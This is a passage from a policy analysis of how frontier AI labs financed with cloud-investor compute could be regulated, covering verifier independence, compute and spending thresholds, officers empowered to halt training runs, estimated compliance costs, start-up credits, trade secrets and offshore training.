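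Neither A nor B could audit the lab under that rule. But if A owned 30% of an audit firm as well as 12% of the lab, the firm and the lab would have no stake in each other, so the firm could apparently take the job. The federal bill is stricter about the licensed *independent verification organisations* that would assess the largest developers, which must show independence from the AI industry as a whole. This requirement applies only to assessments of developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years and had more than $5 billion in revenue, so it would not cover the lab in the test case, which has spent $9 billion.

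These auditors would also examine only the lab. To deal with the conflict of interest described earlier, a rule would have to require an independent firm to check A's and B's usage records too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a demanding test in which a data centre trusted by both sides repeats part of the declared work to confirm it took place. Repeating 1% of this run would take 840,000 chip-hours and cost about $1.7 million. The test would show that the lab did the work it declared, but it couldn't rule out undeclared work.

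The federal bill gives verifiers weak incentives to do their job well. The lab chooses and pays its verifier, and nobody can sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. It would be better for the regulator to choose the verifier and charge the lab.

If the duty applied only to suppliers that own at least 5% of a lab, B could avoid it by selling down to 4.9% while keeping its cloud contract. A second test, based on how much the supplier earns from the lab, would cover both B and C.

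### Regulating the company

Rules for frontier AI could instead apply to large developers as companies, regardless of the size of any particular training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Their sample law covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, though they offer that sum only as an illustration.

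One of their reasons is that training compute is hard to define and getting harder. Legislators would have to decide whether to count the compute used to produce artificial training data, to repeat work after a failure, and to continue learning after release. Training compute is also becoming a less reliable guide to how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, was almost certainly too small for California's vetoed SB 1047 to cover, but it could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding.

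Ball and Ramakrishnan's other main reason is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A lab might let a foreign government steal an important algorithm, or quietly abolish an internal safety committee. They compare labs with banks, which regulators supervise as companies because their products change quickly and a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, normally stays the same after it leaves the factory.

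Their argument is stronger now than in 2025. In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A spending test would cover the lab in the test case however it divided its work between clouds. The lab might have to tell the regulator regularly about any dangerous new abilities in the models it was training, storing or selling. But the test would not reveal A's and B's influence unless the rules also required its disclosure. The test would probably cover A and B too if they build their own models, but their duties would concern their own AI work.

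The Institute for Law & AI wrote in April 2025, before the paper appeared, that compute thresholds combined with other measures were preferable for now to developer-level thresholds. The Center for Data Innovation wants the federal government to develop and update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this approach would give labs a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities. They concede that company-wide rules may not be enough if small firms can one day build very dangerous models.

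*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that measures of cost other than training compute are hard to compare between developers, though it also says compute should not be the only threshold. A cloud investor's discount can make the comparison harder still. With a 40% discount, a lab could record $1.2 billion of computing as $720 million and perhaps fall below a $1 billion threshold. Valuing the computing at market prices, as SB 1047 would have done, would prevent this.

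The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches by defining a large developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years and had more than $50 million in revenue. Spending includes amounts "paid or incurred", so credits should count as the lab uses them, although the bill doesn't say at what price. A lab whose models each took 9 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under the bill, however much it spent. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. It should do the reverse, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute a given model needs.

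Companies could try to stay under the spending threshold by splitting up. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts and regulators to handle this, because other areas of law already treat companies under common control as one. That works if the lab's founders control both halves, but less well if the lab, A and B each own a third of a joint venture that spends $900 million a year, because the venture is below the threshold and nobody controls it. A law would need to combine the spending of companies that act in concert, as well as those with a common owner.

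The FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate is too narrow even for simple cases. It mentions only control "through an intermediary", so, read literally, it excludes a direct parent company.

Under another form of company regulation, the industry would write the rules with government supervision. A Cato Institute commentary points to FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers this way. An article in Lawfare proposes a body of this kind whose rules would bind every frontier developer, and says careful design can prevent the industry from capturing it. Cloud investors would make capture harder to prevent. A and B develop models themselves, so they would presumably be members and help write the rules for a lab they partly own.

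### Someone who can stop the run

Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board as one possible requirement, without endorsing it. The Illinois text and the federal bill would have auditors assess whether a lab has named senior staff to carry out its safety plan and given them enough power, but neither requires that anyone be able to stop a training run.

Since 2016, British banks have had to give regulators a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. Regulators can fine a manager personally for not taking reasonable steps to prevent a breach of the rules in their area. An AI law could require a similar statement naming the person who can stop a training run and their deputies for nights and weekends.

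In the test case, that officer could halt the work on all three clouds, since the lab's engineers direct the jobs. A worried regulator would know whom to call, but not whether the officer would be willing to act. Stopping can be expensive. If 20,000 chips stood idle for 30 days at $2 an hour each, the lab would owe $28.8 million for computing time it didn't use. A rule could make cloud companies add the lost time to the end of the contract, though they would probably charge more. An officer paid largely in the lab's shares would also have much the same conflict of interest as A and B.

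Each cloud company should name someone too. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A suspension order would bind the lab, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly helps the work continue, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. A, B and C would therefore probably have to stop serving the run once they knew of the order. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it.

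The lab could avoid its own officer's authority by licensing the unfinished model to A and letting A's engineers complete the run. To prevent this, the officer's authority would have to continue after the weights are licensed, with A agreeing in the licence to obey a stop order.

### What the changes would cost

The table gives rough guesses for one year, assuming that ordinary staff cost $250,000 each.

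| Change | Assumption | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching reports | Two people at each of the four companies | $2.0m |
| Disclosure of ties | 400 hours of lawyers' time at $1,000 an hour | $0.4m |
| Independent checks | 10,000 hours of specialists' time at $400 an hour, plus repeating 1% of the run | $5.7m |
| Company-wide duties | 40 people at the lab | $10.0m |
| Named officer | An officer and four deputies at $600,000 each | $3.0m |
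| Total | | $21.1m |

The total is about 13% of the cost of this run but only 0.7% of the lab's yearly spending on research and development. Matching reports and disclosure cost the least and would fill the largest gaps in what regulators know, so they are the best place to start.

### Small labs and start-up credits

A regulator could exempt every deal with less than $5 million of credits and still cover every training run of 10^25 FLOP or more. This would spare many small companies that depend on start-up credits from heavy paperwork, since these credits are usually worth a few hundred thousand dollars at most. At $2 per chip-hour, $350,000 buys 175,000 chip-hours, enough for about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1/400 of California's threshold.

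The difficult case is a young lab with $1 billion of credits and $5 million in cash. It can train a frontier model, but it can't pay auditors or lawyers with credits. The FRONTIER Act would spare it most of the duties if its revenue over three years was below $50 million. It would be better to let the regulator choose the auditor and charge the cloud investor, which can afford an audit if it can provide $1 billion of computing.

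### Trade secrets

The reports would show when a lab planned its next model and how much computing it needed, which its rivals would want to know. If cloud companies shared their records with each other, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests, A and B would learn how much the lab was buying from their competitors. If each company reported only to the regulator, the regulator could add up the lab's purchases and nobody else would see the total.

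Legislators could copy some existing protections for labs' secrets. Auditors in Illinois must follow the lab's security protocols, according to DLA Piper (2026). The federal bill lets labs black out secrets in published reports but gives the government the full version, and it exempts the verifiers' assessments from freedom-of-information requests. A regulator could still suffer a leak or a hack, so it should routinely collect information on chip-hours, ownership and contract rights, but look at code or training data only at the lab's premises.

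### More power for the biggest clouds

Large cloud companies can spread the cost of compliance over more customers. Reporting that costs $500,000 a year would equal 0.7% of A's $70 million share of the run, but 5% of a small provider's $10 million contract. The government could reduce the difference by supplying free reporting software and asking only for figures that every provider already needs for billing.

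The objection is stronger against rules that ask cloud companies to judge their customers. A cloud company that can refuse a run because it looks unsafe can also use that power in a negotiation. This is a good reason to leave safety decisions to the lab's officer and the government, and to require cloud companies only to report and to obey orders.

### Training abroad

A lab could also move its training to another country. Leaving A and B would be expensive because of its purchase commitments, but both companies may have data centres overseas that the lab could use without breaking either contract. A reporting duty should therefore apply to American cloud companies wherever their machines are.

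Company-wide rules are harder to escape in this way because they apply to the lab itself. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a model there, wherever it trained the model. A foreign cloud company with no American business would be a bigger problem. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) points out that monitoring through cloud companies works only if they cooperate with the authorities. If C were such a company, the American regulator would have to rely on the lab's own account of the 21 million chip-hours, unless C's government required a report and shared it.
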